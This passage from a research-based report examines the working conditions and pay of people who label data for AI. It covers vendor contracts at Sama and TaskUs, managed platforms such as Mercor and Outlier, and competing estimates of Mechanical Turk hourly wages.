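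As of October 2025, Sama gave none of its workers in Kenya and Uganda a permanent contract, however long they had worked there. One man had worked on a series of fixed-term contracts since 2021. A woman who labelled images had a contract that came up for renewal every six months. New staff started on a training contract of up to ten days. Fairwork found that Sama paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ended without renewal.

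Workers say they are "benched" when they are between contracts. They receive no wages or benefits while they wait for the next project, and they may not get a place on it. After pressure from Fairwork, Sama agreed that returning workers could take paid sick leave immediately if they had previously completed two consecutive months in Kenya or one month in Uganda. A gap between contracts therefore no longer delays sick leave for these workers, but it is still unpaid.

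Even workers who still had a contract said that fear of the bench made them work longer and keep quiet about problems. In theory they had the right to complain about unpaid overtime, but the company could decline to renew their contracts without mentioning the complaint. Sama has promised not to use grievance records in renewal decisions, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether this worked.

Sama has a case for tying contracts to the length of projects, because a vendor cannot be sure of future work, and if a client leaves after eight months, somebody has to bear the cost of the idle staff. The practice is also an improvement, since Sama previously gave people contracts that ran out before the project did, and Fairwork awarded it a point for the change. But in 2023 Sama also committed to making one-year contracts the default, and two years later it had not done so.

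Fairwork's interviews don't show how common each complaint was. Sama refused the researchers access to its sites and would not allow a company-wide survey, so they recruited interviewees through unions, other contacts and social media. They also examined company documents and met management, so their account of the contract terms is more reliable than their account of the workplace atmosphere.

Other vendors in Kenya offer similarly short terms. CloudFactory now gives people contracts of three or six months on new projects, according to WageIndicator, which presents this as a sign of progress after two years of campaigning by the Data Labelers Association. This suggests that workers' earlier contracts there were no longer than that.

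### The African questionnaire

Pidoux and colleagues offer the most detailed figures on contracts and hours. Academics, the organisation PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union ran the study together from August 2024 to March 2025. Union members described their experiences in weekly online meetings, and the academics turned recurring problems into survey questions. The members then checked the wording and timed how long the form took. The union sent the link through its network, and 81 people replied anonymously. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

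Sixty-three people gave the length of their contract:

| Length of contract | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 7 | 11% |
| Under 3 months | 15 | 24% |
| 3 to 6 months | 5 | 8% |
| 6 to 12 months | 22 | 35% |
| Over 12 months | 14 | 22% |

Two-thirds therefore had a contract of a year or less. Some of those without a contract may have been platform workers, since a few respondents named Upwork or Remotasks among their employers. Of the 55 who answered a question about renewals, 20 had renewed at least three times and 13 had never renewed. Repeated renewal suggests that many vendors needed staff for much longer than the contracts they offered.

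Sama workers accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts under three months and 18 of the 20 cases of three or more renewals. This fits Fairwork's 2023 finding that Sama relied on short rolling contracts. Sama acknowledged that these contracts were a source of insecurity. At Majorel, contracts of 6 to 12 months were more common.

Of 62 respondents, 38 (61%) said they actually worked more than eight hours a day, though the answers don't distinguish a nine-hour day from a twelve-hour one. These longer days can't all be counted as overtime beyond the contract, because 27 of 61 respondents (44%) had contracts for more than eight hours. The clearest discrepancy was again at Sama, where 11 of the 24 people with contracts for six to eight hours said they worked longer. Most respondents from Majorel kept to their contracted range.

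The sample is too narrow to describe the industry. Of the 66 people who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. All but three of the 81 respondents were content moderators, and only 18 of those moderators also labelled data. About 70% of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. Sixty-seven respondents were unemployed when they replied, so many were describing past jobs, some of which had ended badly. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's questionnaire, although people still in work may be too frightened to answer.

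Pidoux and colleagues call their study exploratory and acknowledge most of these limits, but they still conclude that poor conditions are "consistent across companies and countries". Their figures can't support that conclusion, because only four respondents were outside Kenya and conditions differed clearly between the two main employers. The figures are good evidence that Sama repeatedly used very short contracts, but weaker evidence about other employers.

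### The Philippines, India and beyond

The largest vendors have most of their staff outside Kenya, although Kenya has attracted the most research and litigation. TaskUs had about 38,100 people in the Philippines and 15,900 in India at the end of 2025, compared with just over 3,000 at Sama in Kenya. TaskUs also operates in Colombia, Mexico and several European countries. AI services brought in 18% of its revenue, or about $213 million, but the company does not say how many of its staff did that work.

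TaskUs handles the loss of a client differently from Sama, at least in what it tells investors. It warns that a cancelled contract could leave it with "unassigned employees", which would reduce its profits until it found them other work, and that it might have to pay severance. So TaskUs expects to bear some of the cost that falls on workers on Sama's bench. It is better able to do so because it can move people among about 200 clients.

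An annual report is written to warn shareholders, and it does not show how many employees in Manila or Bogotá have permanent contracts or how long they wait between projects. Among employees who had been at TaskUs for more than 180 days, 26.6% left voluntarily in 2025, which suggests that the jobs have their own drawbacks.

Data-work firms in Madagascar also used short contracts, so the practice is not unique to Kenya. The contrast with TaskUs suggests that a vendor's size and how widely its business is spread across clients may matter as much as the country. A small firm with one dominant client has little to offer its staff when that client leaves, whatever the local law on permanent jobs.

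## Which work goes to which arrangement, and the forms in between

Until 2026, buyers could hire either the crowd or a vendor through Ground Truth, a labelling service from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Set up your workforce* describes three types of worker: "public" workers were independent contractors on Mechanical Turk, "private" workers were the buyer's own employees or contractors, and "vendor" workers came from outside labelling firms. Amazon's guidance on choosing between the crowd and vendors is informative because Amazon sold access to both and had little reason to disparage either.

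Mechanical Turk had the most workers and usually gave the fastest results, at any hour, according to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*. But AWS told buyers not to send these workers confidential, personal or medical information, and a job failed unless the buyer declared that its data contained nothing that could identify a person. A carmaker whose street photographs showed recognisable faces would probably have had to blur them or find other workers. AWS also did not offer Mechanical Turk workers for labelling video frames or 3D point clouds (measurements from a car's laser scanner), so a carmaker needed a vendor or its own staff for those.

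Amazon vetted the vendors for confidentiality, service guarantees or special skills. The vendors had to restrict access to their premises and transmit data securely, and Amazon audited them regularly, according to AWS's *Use two additional data labeling services for your Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. One vendor, StarTek, was a business process outsourcing firm with staff in the Philippines, Honduras, India, Brazil and Jamaica.

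The recruitment site ZipRecruiter chose a vendor because it wanted to train a model on people's CVs, which are confidential. It considered using its own staff, but that would have taken them away from their normal work for months, so it hired the labelling company iMerit and got thousands of annotations in a fraction of the time. This account comes from a promotional AWS post, *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Keeps Simplifying Labeling Workflows*, which may exaggerate the speed, but ZipRecruiter's reason for avoiding the crowd matches Amazon's own rules.

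The two arrangements also control quality in different ways. Mechanical Turk buyers relied on comparing several people's answers, and AWS advised that extra workers could improve the labels on complex jobs but might make no difference on simple ones. A vendor can train a team and keep it on the project, which is worth paying for when the rules take days to learn. But a team of 50, however well trained, cannot provide the recordings if a developer needs 5,000 different voices.

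### A study across three continents

Tubaro and colleagues studied how buyers' choices work out in practice. They expected preparation tasks, especially creating raw data, to go to open marketplaces, where a buyer can get large volumes quickly from strangers. They expected verification and impersonation to go to firms, because these tasks demand closer supervision and more trust. Between 2018 and 2022 they gathered evidence in four settings:

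| Setting | Questionnaires from workers | Interviews and visits |
|---|---|---|
| France | 908, from one French platform | 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and data-service providers |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215 interviews, 180 of them with workers, and observation at four companies |
| Spain and Latin America | 2,428, from two international platforms | 58 interviews with workers |
| Egypt | None | Interviews with managers at three companies |

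Workers did preparation tasks under every arrangement. French platform workers recorded their voices, removed names from CVs and tagged objects in pictures. Venezuelans sold sets of selfies for face-recognition datasets at $3 to $5 a set, but worried about how else the buyer might use their faces. In Madagascar, companies entered product data for online shops, transcribed newspaper articles and updated maps for military use.

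Verification was less widespread. In Madagascar the team found it only in formal companies, and in France it went through combinations of platforms and firms. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American company that owned the assistant had bought the work from a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor recruited workers, and a contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day. Tubaro and colleagues call such chains "deep labour", after the many layers of a deep neural network. The intermediaries train and monitor people without employing them, which gives the client more control than an open marketplace would.

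The match between task and arrangement is only approximate. In Madagascar, both informal operations and formal companies did impersonation work. Updating military maps counts as preparation, yet it needed access to sensitive data. Amazon offered Mechanical Turk workers for human review through its Augmented AI service, as long as the material contained no personal information. Confidentiality and the amount of explanation a task needs therefore seem to be better guides to where it goes than its stage in AI production. Tubaro and colleagues similarly argue that a buyer needs a closer relationship once workers see confidential material or have to understand how the buyer's technology works.

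### Does the arrangement matter to the workers?

Most research on data work has attributed the workers' poor position to their lack of an employment contract. Tubaro and colleagues attribute it to outsourcing itself. Outsourced workers help to earn the AI developer's profits but have no standing to bargain for a share of them, and the suppliers that engage them compete on price.

On this view, an employment contract does not help much if the employer is a small subcontractor with little money, as in Madagascar, so changing platform workers' legal status would leave much of the problem unsolved. The team recommends adding laws like the one in France that holds large companies responsible for labour rights along their supply chains, including abroad.

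Their own findings show that the arrangement matters, though. Besides steadier pay, workers at firm-like employers had more job security and a limited chance of promotion. Large orders gave their employers at least a little bargaining power, and some projects lasted a few years.

Venezuelan platform workers had none of this stability. One platform temporarily restricted them to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly to get a more varied group of workers and partly because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues attributed the quality problems mainly to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. Under the quota, people who worked too slowly got nothing because others finished the available tasks first, whereas employees on a team with a large order don't have to compete with their colleagues for each picture.

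It is plausible that outsourcing cuts all these workers off from the AI developer's wealth, whatever their status. The argument's other claim, that status makes little difference, is harder to accept because the workers with employment contracts had more predictable incomes.

But the study can't show that employment caused the improvement. Malagasy firms also had longer orders and closer relationships with their clients, so a contractor on an equally long project might also have had steady pay. Contractors' circumstances also varied widely. More than two-thirds of the French respondents had another job, while many Venezuelans needed platform work to earn a currency that held its value. The team surveyed Spanish speakers online but did most of the Malagasy fieldwork in person, so it rules out strict comparison between countries.

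A better test would follow similar people in one city, some employed and some self-employed, doing the same task for the same client. Testing the point about exclusion would also mean comparing them with data workers whom AI developers employ directly, a comparison the study lacks. For now, the most reasonable reading is that a job with a vendor is better than open-market work in some important ways but leaves the worker at the poor end of the supply chain.

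### Managed platforms

Much of the work now goes through managed platforms, which fit neither model. They recruit people online, train them for a particular client's project and supervise them, but treat them as self-employed. Scale AI, a large American data company, has run two such platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Surge AI and Mercor are competitors. Appen and Clickworker began as self-service marketplaces but increasingly offer managed projects, as Tubaro and colleagues note. The French platform in their study made the same change.

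This arrangement gives a buyer some of the advantages of a vendor, with a workforce it can expand or drop quickly. It also makes it easier to hire specialists for a few hours a week. Recruiters have recently advertised $400 an hour for lawyers to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Mercor's terms show how much supervision can accompany self-employment. In late 2026, a Mercor job listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offered $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for an AI lab's models. The successful applicant would work about 10 to 20 hours a week as an independent contractor, earning roughly $500 to $1,200 a week. Mercor could extend the project, shorten it or end it early. Applicants had a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then took a short paid test.

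Hourly contracts are the most common kind at Mercor. Each has a weekly limit on hours, which only the project team can raise. Contractors must run an application called Insightful whenever they work, and it may take a few screenshots an hour. Mercor pays for honest work even if the result is poor, though poor work can get someone removed from the project. On Mechanical Turk, nobody watched the worker's screen, but the requester could refuse to pay for a bad answer.

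Mercor can deduct hours when it believes a contractor was idle, used AI against the rules or submitted worthless work. In an example from Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, a contractor leaves the timer running and records six hours but works for only two. A human reviewer checks the screenshots and activity logs, and Mercor emails the contractor about the deduction and pays for two hours. The contractor can dispute the deduction during the next pay period, but Mercor's second decision is final. A contractor who has hours deducted will probably be removed from the project.

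Some Mercor contracts pay for a finished set of items instead, often on projects that involve rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an AI's answers). Under a hypothetical contract to write ten rubrics for $300, a contractor would earn $50 an hour if the job took six hours and $25 if it took twelve. She would receive nothing until Mercor had approved all ten. In this respect the contract is harsher than Mechanical Turk's, under which a worker with nine approved HITs and one rejection still collected nine payments. Mercor also warns that the contract may become void without further notice if the client changes its plans.

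If a client reorganises the work during a project, Mercor may propose switching everyone from hourly pay to a rate per task, or the reverse. It announces the change in advance, which is more notice than Amazon promised its workers, and promises never to reprice completed work. A contractor can reject the new terms, but Mercor may then pause or end the contract, so someone who depends on the income may not feel free to refuse.

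Outlier's contributors are also independent contractors, but they have no minimum hours and can turn down projects, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*. Pay depends on expertise, location, skills test results and the project's needs. Outlier pays lower rates while people are learning a new project and during what it calls "project overtime phases". Contributors do much of the supervision themselves by reviewing one another's tasks. Scale AI has tested a way for contributors to ask for more explanation of the feedback they receive, and lets them take screening tests to qualify for new projects (Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors*).

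A headline rate is therefore a poor guide to weekly earnings. John, a contractor interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, found that training and overtime paid less than ordinary tasks and that his earnings had fallen below the national minimum wage. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place.

Advertised rates also vary widely. On 4 December 2026, roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Some of that gap probably reflects the mix of professions in the category. For the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically offered a little over four times as much as the worst. AITraining.jobs is a commercial job board that collects advertisements, and it has no data on how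 many hours successful applicants get.

Uber has also moved into this business, supplying contractors to Google and other clients. Four of these contractors spoke to the journalist Bitter (2026) for *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs elsewhere, but they described chaotic scheduling and sudden changes. Two had recently lost the work. Four people can't represent all of Uber's contractors, but their complaints show that self-employment does not always give workers control over their hours.

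Managed platforms give the buyer much of the supervision that a vendor provides, but do not take on an employer's duties to the workers. Contractors have sued several of these platforms over this.

### Vendors with freelancers, and freelancers with helpers

Outsourcing firms sometimes hire freelancers too. TELUS Digital, which runs customer service and other functions for large companies, has advertised for independent contractors to rate search results from home. In its 2026 listing *Content Reviewer*, the company estimated earnings at $14 an hour but based pay on the number of tasks completed. Although TELUS Digital is an outsourcing firm, these workers' terms are closer to those of Mechanical Turk. The type of company a client hires therefore doesn't reliably indicate which contract the worker gets.

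The same listing allowed only one participant per household and warned that TELUS Digital might remove every account linked to a household that broke the rule. Mechanical Turk's security checks could ban relatives who shared an internet connection, according to Kauffman. Such rules help stop one person from opening several accounts and answering the same question twice. They also shut out honest relatives, and in Venezuela, families and neighbours commonly do platform work together.

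Some workers become small subcontractors. In Madagascar, where home internet is expensive, Tubaro and colleagues found people with good reputations on international platforms who took on more tasks than they could do alone. They passed the extra work to friends and relatives, who did it in living rooms or cybercafés without formal employment. The platform may not know that several people are behind one account. The helpers have no contract with the platform or the client, so they depend on the account holder to pay them.

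Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, describe related practices in Bangladesh, where they interviewed 34 people involved in platform work and spent nearly 60 hours observing training classes. Some workers used borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location to pass as freelancers in the United States. Others rented computers in cybercafés. Only 15 of the 34 did data annotation, and many also did design or web development, so these tactics belong to online freelancing in general. They weaken a supposed advantage of the open market, because a client that pays for a varied group of people in particular countries may not get one.

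Workers can also need intermediaries to get their money. Venezuelans often had to use several online payment companies, individual brokers or the black market to turn their earnings into cash they could spend. Each step could add a fee and a risk of losing money. An employee whose firm pays her in local currency avoids this problem, even if the wage is low.

### Where Mechanical Turk's customers and workers went

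No public count tracks where people went after Mechanical Turk closed, but many buyers had clearly left before then. Robinson runs CloudResearch, whose software helped academics recruit participants through Mechanical Turk. In *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*, Robinson reports that thousands of researchers used the software to run studies every day at its peak, but fewer than ten did by 2026. Robinson blames a decline in data quality that began in 2018 and that Amazon never properly addressed.

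CloudResearch has a reason to stress Mechanical Turk's faults because it sells a competing service, to which Robinson reports almost all of its customers have moved. Researchers could also post studies on Mechanical Turk without CloudResearch's software. But others besides competitors were concerned about quality. According to The Next Web, researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46% of the workers they studied were using AI to complete their tasks, which gave buyers who wanted human answers good reason to look elsewhere.

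Some customers stayed until the end. In September 2026, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln told researchers with studies in progress to arrange their own replacements and get its ethics board to approve the changes (Lee, 2026, *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*). Krista Pawloski, a long-time Mechanical Turk worker and an organiser with Turkopticon, said insurance and travel companies were also looking for alternatives at short notice.

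Prolific, founded in 2014, courted Mechanical Turk's academic customers. When Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers after 30 July, Prolific offered researchers a £50 coupon to try its service (Osbourne, 2026, *What's New*). Prolific had begun to focus on AI data work in 2023, and Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates that its revenue was running at about $350 million a year by April 2026. That figure shows strong demand for people whose identity has been checked, but much of that demand may come from AI companies that never used Mechanical Turk.

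Amazon did not name a replacement for Mechanical Turk in its closure notice. Existing Ground Truth customers could still send work to vendors or their own staff, but Amazon also closed Ground Truth to new customers on 30 July and plans no new features for it (AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*).

Less is known about the workers. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published in In These Times, Pawloski writes that many had moved to competing platforms over the years, and names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the companies that took Amazon's market share. Turkopticon began helping workers on other platforms too. But Pawloski gives no numbers, and Amazon never published how many people were still active on Mechanical Turk when it closed.

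Some workers can move between these arrangements more easily than others. Mercor's listing for generalists required a recent Apple computer and either current or recent master's-level study, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" with two to three years' experience. Someone who had tagged photographs for ten years might do the job well but not qualify. The TELUS Digital work was closer to photo tagging, but it paid about a quarter of Mercor's advertised rate.

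## From piece rate to hourly wage on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk paid by the HIT, so nobody on the site had an hourly wage. To compare its pay with a minimum wage or an employee's earnings, researchers had to work one out. The usual measure is the effective hourly wage:

effective hourly wage = approved rewards ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

Paid time is the time a worker spent on HITs that requesters approved. Unpaid time is the time she spent on everything else she had to do to earn the money, such as searching for HITs, starting HITs she could not finish and doing work that a requester then rejected.

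Suppose a worker spends two hours on the site one evening. She submits 30 HITs that pay 20 cents each and take three minutes each, which is $6.00 for 90 minutes, or $4.00 an hour. She also spends 12 minutes searching and 18 minutes on a survey that she abandons because the last page won't load. Over the full two hours, she has made $3.00 an hour. Then a requester rejects one of the 30 HITs. She loses 20 cents, and the three minutes she spent on that HIT become unpaid:

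$5.80 ÷ (87 paid minutes + 33 unpaid minutes) = $5.80 ÷ 2 hours = $2.90 an hour

The searching and the broken survey cost her a dollar an hour, and the rejection cost her ten cents.

### The requester's fee

Amazon added its fee to the reward, so workers received only part of what requesters paid. At the basic 20% rate, a HIT with a 20-cent reward cost the requester 24 cents, of which the worker got 83%. The worker's share fell to 71% on HITs with ten or more assignments, where the fee was 40%, and to half on a label that paid one cent, because the minimum fee was also one cent.

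The fee explains only a small part of the low pay. In the example, the requesters paid $6.96 for the 29 approved HITs. If Amazon had charged no fee and the requesters had passed the whole saving on to the worker, pay would have risen from $2.90 to $3.48 an hour. Without the searching and the broken survey, pay would have been $3.87 an hour.

A vendor's price also covers work that requesters on Mechanical Turk did themselves, so the 83% is not directly comparable with the share of a client's payment that the vendor spends on wages.

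### Timing 3.8 million HITs

The best-known figures on pay come from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018). They are based on logs from Crowd Workers, a browser extension that showed workers the hourly rates of tasks. The extension recorded 2,676 workers and 3.8 million HITs between September 2014 and January 2017. Most of the records date from the end of 2015 to the end of 2016, about ten years before the site closed.

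The extension recorded when a worker accepted a HIT and when she submitted or returned it, but not what she did in between. The researchers' "interval-based" method adds up these intervals for each worker and divides her rewards by the total. This understates pay if she holds several HITs at once, as 61% of the workers did, often to stop others from taking them. It can also overstate pay, because it ignores the time between HITs.

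For example, a worker accepts three ten-cent HITs at 10:00 and submits them at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06. Half a minute later she accepts a fourth, which takes two minutes. The intervals from acceptance to submission are two, four, six and two minutes, or 14 minutes in total, so her 40 cents works out at $1.71 an hour, although only eight and a half minutes have passed.

The "cluster-based" method merges overlapping HITs into one stretch of time. It gives six minutes for the first three HITs and two for the fourth, or $3.00 an hour. A second version also joins HITs less than a minute apart and counts the gap as work, which brings the example to eight and a half minutes and $2.82 an hour. The researchers chose one minute because longer limits made little difference to the number of clusters. Any longer gap counted as time off, even if the worker spent it searching for HITs.

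| Method | Time it includes | Median per worker | Mean per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Every HIT from acceptance to submission or return, with overlaps counted more than once | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Cluster, no gaps | The same HITs, with overlaps counted once | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Cluster, gaps under a minute | As above, plus the short gaps between HITs | $1.99 | $3.32 |

The choice of method changes the median hourly wage by only 34 cents. All three methods count the unpaid time workers spent on HITs they returned.

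By the interval method, 111 workers (4%) averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Few of them can have been living on these earnings, because at least half had recorded no more than 12 HITs. The researchers did not know which countries the workers lived in, so $7.25 is a benchmark that may not have been the minimum wage where they worked.

### Why the average requester paid $11.58

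In the same logs, the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. This is compatible with a median wage of about $2, because each requester counts once in the average, however much work it posted. If nine requesters each post a single HIT paying $12 an hour, and a tenth posts 991 HITs paying $2 an hour, the average requester pays $11 an hour. But if all the HITs take equally long, the average pay per hour worked is $2.09.

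The real market was also uneven. The data contained only one HIT from each of 3,667 requesters, but 405,709 HITs from another. A few requesters with extremely high hourly rates pulled up the average. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour, and only about a quarter paid more than $7.25. These figures leave out returned HITs, so they show what requesters paid for finished work, not what workers earned for all their time.

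Pay also depended on the type of task. Hara and colleagues sorted HITs by the words in their titles, descriptions and keywords. Median pay was $1.26 an hour for "content creation", which included photo tagging, transcription and translation. It was $4.88 for surveys and $8.94 for "interpretation and analysis", which included sorting images into categories and evaluating videos. Data work for AI could be among the worst-paid or the best-paid work on the site, because tagging photos and classifying them fell into different categories.

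HITs with higher rewards tended to pay more per hour. The researchers' statistical model predicts $2.06 an hour for a one-cent HIT, $7.25 for a 64-cent HIT and $8.84 for a one-dollar HIT. But the reward explained only 18% of the variation in hourly pay, so it was an unreliable guide to what a HIT would pay per hour. HITs that required a qualification paid only slightly more than the rest, with a median of $2.63 an hour compared with $2.45.

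An individual worker could earn more by looking for better requesters, and the researchers recommend tools to help. This could not have worked for everyone, because well-paid HITs were limited and each one a worker accepted left one fewer for others.

### Time spent on returned tasks

Workers spent 45,778 (32%) of the 143,981 hours in the interval records on HITs that they returned unfinished. The logs do not record why. A worker might have found the instructions unclear, the page broken or the task longer than it looked.

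Rejection wasted much less time. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about a million HITs, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of them, which accounted for 240 hours of work. Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rate, so some workers probably returned HITs to avoid rejection. Gaps of under a minute between HITs added about 4,600 hours.

The figure for returned HITs is probably too high as a measure of wasted work. The interval totals count time more than once when HITs overlap, and merging the overlaps reduces the 143,981 hours to 98,427. Half of the returned HITs lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones contributed much of the time. The researchers removed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted HITs as unreliable, but their counts imply that they did not do the same for returned HITs. A worker who accepted a HIT, left for two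 hours and then returned it could therefore have added two hours to the total.

Hara and colleagues also write that the median wage rises to $3.18 if one ignores unpaid work. This is 80% higher than $1.77, but the difference is not a reliable measure of how much unpaid work lowers pay, because $1.77 is the median across workers, while $3.18 is the median across clusters of HITs, where a very active worker can count thousands of times. The $3.18 also appears to include returned HITs, so it does not exclude the largest source of unpaid time.

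The paper's totals allow a fairer comparison. The 2,666 workers left after the trimming earned $95.96 on average, or about $256,000 in total. That is $1.78 an hour over all the interval hours, or $2.61 over the hours on submitted HITs alone. Pay would therefore have been a little under 50% higher without the returned HITs, and even that is an overestimate if workers were away from the screen for some of the time.

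### A closer look at unpaid time

In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) used a browser extension to exclude idle time. The extension counted time on a page only if the worker had it open in front of them and was typing, scrolling, clicking or moving the mouse. The researchers paid 100 workers $10 each to use it for a week, during which the workers completed 40,903 HITs.

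The median wage was $3.76 an hour for time spent on HITs and $2.83 with unpaid work included. The researchers excluded breaks from both paid and unpaid time, along with the period between accepting a HIT and first interacting with it, which they assumed workers spent reading the instructions. Workers have to read the instructions to do the job, and counting that time would have lowered both figures.

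The extension also showed what unpaid work the workers did. Nearly all of them (97%) checked their dashboard, perhaps to see whether requesters had paid them, and 92% started HITs that they later returned. Only 37% worked on HITs that ran out of time before they could submit them, but this activity had the highest median time, at 4.5 minutes a day. The workers who lost the most time this way tended to have reserved many HITs at once and reached some of them too late. Others repeatedly checked particular requesters' pages for new HITs.

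According to the paper, workers spent 33% of their time on unpaid work. It defines this as a share of total time, and the median workday does contain 67 minutes on HITs and 33 minutes of unpaid work. But if a third of every hour was unpaid, $3.76 should have fallen to about $2.52. The published figure fits a different definition, in which unpaid time equals 33% of paid time:

$3.76 ÷ 1.33 = $2.83

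Unpaid work would then make up a quarter of total time. The discrepancy could be a mistake, but medians do not have to be consistent with each other, because the worker with the median earnings may not be the one with the median hours. For example, dividing the median daily earnings of $8.07 by the median 67 minutes gives $7.23 an hour, nearly twice the median wage in the paper. The safest conclusion is that unpaid work reduced the median wage by about a quarter.

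Toxtli and colleagues consider their $3.76 roughly in line with the $3.18 from the earlier study, but here too the first figure is for workers and the second for clusters of HITs. Their sample is also small, with 41 people in the United States, 45 in India and 14 elsewhere. Unpaid work took up 23% of the Americans' time and 45% of the Indians', although the difference in minutes was not statistically significant. It took up 20% for the 21 workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification and 43% for the others. The Masters may have learned from experience to avoid bad HITs, or the qualification may have given them access to better ones.

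### Surveys and records showing higher pay

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, asked workers how much they earned in a typical week and how many paid and unpaid hours they worked. Berg (2018), in *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work*, reports the results for Mechanical Turk:

| Workers | Year | Respondents | Median for paid time | Median for all time |
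|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | about 650 | $6.00 | $4.66 |
| United States | 2017 | 222 | $7.50 | $5.63 |
| India | 2015 | 98 | $2.19 | $1.66 |
| India | 2017 | 217 | $2.14 | $1.67 |

The median American worker reported earning more than three times as much as the median Indian worker in 2017. Adjusted for the cost of living, the two medians were almost equal. Most of the Americans still earned little by local standards, and 64% made less than $7.25 an hour when unpaid time was included.

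Across all five platforms in the 2017 survey, workers averaged $4.43 an hour counting only paid time and $3.31 counting unpaid time as well. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, reports this as 20 minutes of unpaid work "every hour". The averages suggest 20 minutes on top of each paid hour, since $4.43 spread over 80 minutes is about $3.32 an hour. Unpaid work therefore took up about a quarter of total working time, much as in the study by Toxtli and colleagues.

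The survey also covered platforms that outlived Mechanical Turk. Clickworker advertised average earnings of $9 an hour, but only 11% of its workers reported making that much, even when only paid time was counted. Prolific asked researchers to pay at least $6.50 an hour, while Mechanical Turk had no hourly minimum. When unpaid time was included, the median Prolific participant reported earning $3.56 an hour, less than the median American on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate covered only the time needed to complete a study, not the time spent finding one or answering screening questions. At £18 an hour, for example, a one-minute survey pays 30 pence, so a worker would have to find 60 of them to earn £18.

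Higher figures also come from CloudResearch, the company whose software academics used to run studies on Mechanical Turk. In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 26 million completed assignments from CloudResearch's database. The mean hourly wage rose from $5.48 in the second half of 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. The calculation counted only the time between starting and finishing a HIT, so it left out time spent searching for HITs and time spent on HITs that workers returned.

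Moss and colleagues also surveyed 2,026 American workers in December 2019, choosing them at random within four levels of experience. The respondents estimated that people could earn a median of $6.48 an hour and a mean of $10.41. The researchers acknowledge that asking what people could earn, rather than what they did earn, may have raised the estimates. They disclose that they all worked for CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in academics feeling comfortable about using the site.

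They call the $2 estimate by Hara and colleagues an outlier and argue that medians hide the occasional well-paid task. In their example, a worker who completes nine tasks at $1 and one at $20 earns a median of $1 per task but a mean of $2.90. This is a good objection to medians across tasks or clusters, including the $3.18, but it does not apply to the $1.77, because Hara and colleagues added up each worker's rewards before finding the median worker, so a $20 task counted in full.

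### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Date of the data | Who or what it covers | Unpaid time included | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | 2014–2017 | Extension users, countries unknown | Returned HITs, and short gaps in one version | Median $1.77 to $2.11 |
| Toxtli and colleagues | Published 2021 | 100 extension users, mostly in the US and India | Most kinds | Median $2.83 |
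| Berg, US workers | 2017 | Survey respondents | Workers' own estimates | Median $5.63 |
| Berg, Indian workers | 2017 | Survey respondents | Workers' own estimates | Median $1.67 |
| Moss and colleagues | End of 2019 | Completed tasks in CloudResearch studies | None | Mean $6.85 |

The type of task explains much of the gap between the log study by Hara and colleagues and the CloudResearch figures. CloudResearch's customers were mainly academics, whose studies paid relatively well. Surveys in the logs of Hara and colleagues paid a mean of $9.30 an hour, well above CloudResearch's $5.48 for late 2015. In both sources, then, surveys paid much more than $2 an hour, but neither figure is a good guide to the pay for transcribing receipts or tagging photographs. Moss and colleagues also report means, which are higher than medians in all of these studies because a minority of tasks and workers had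 far higher hourly rates than the rest.

The date of data collection matters less. CloudResearch's average rose by 25% in about four years, and the median for Americans in the ILO surveys rose by 21% between 2015 and 2017. These increases are too small to explain the gap between $2 and $5 or $6. Besides, Hara and colleagues collected most of their data between the two ILO surveys.

Workers' countries can't be the main reason the log study's figures differ from the ILO's American figures. In the 2017 survey, 36% of Americans made at least $7.25 an hour for all their time, compared with only 4% of workers in the log study. If Americans in the log study had earned as much as those in the survey, they could have made up only about 12% of its sample, even if nobody outside the United States had reached $7.25. Berg estimates that Americans were around 75% of Mechanical Turk workers in 2017.

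The rest of the difference must come largely from who took part and how the researchers measured time. Moss and colleagues note that ordinary surveys on Mechanical Turk attracted the most active and experienced workers, because HITs went to whoever accepted them first. Those workers were better at finding good HITs. By contrast, half of the people in the log study had recorded about six hours of work or less, and Hara and colleagues suspect that the most experienced workers may not have wanted the extension.

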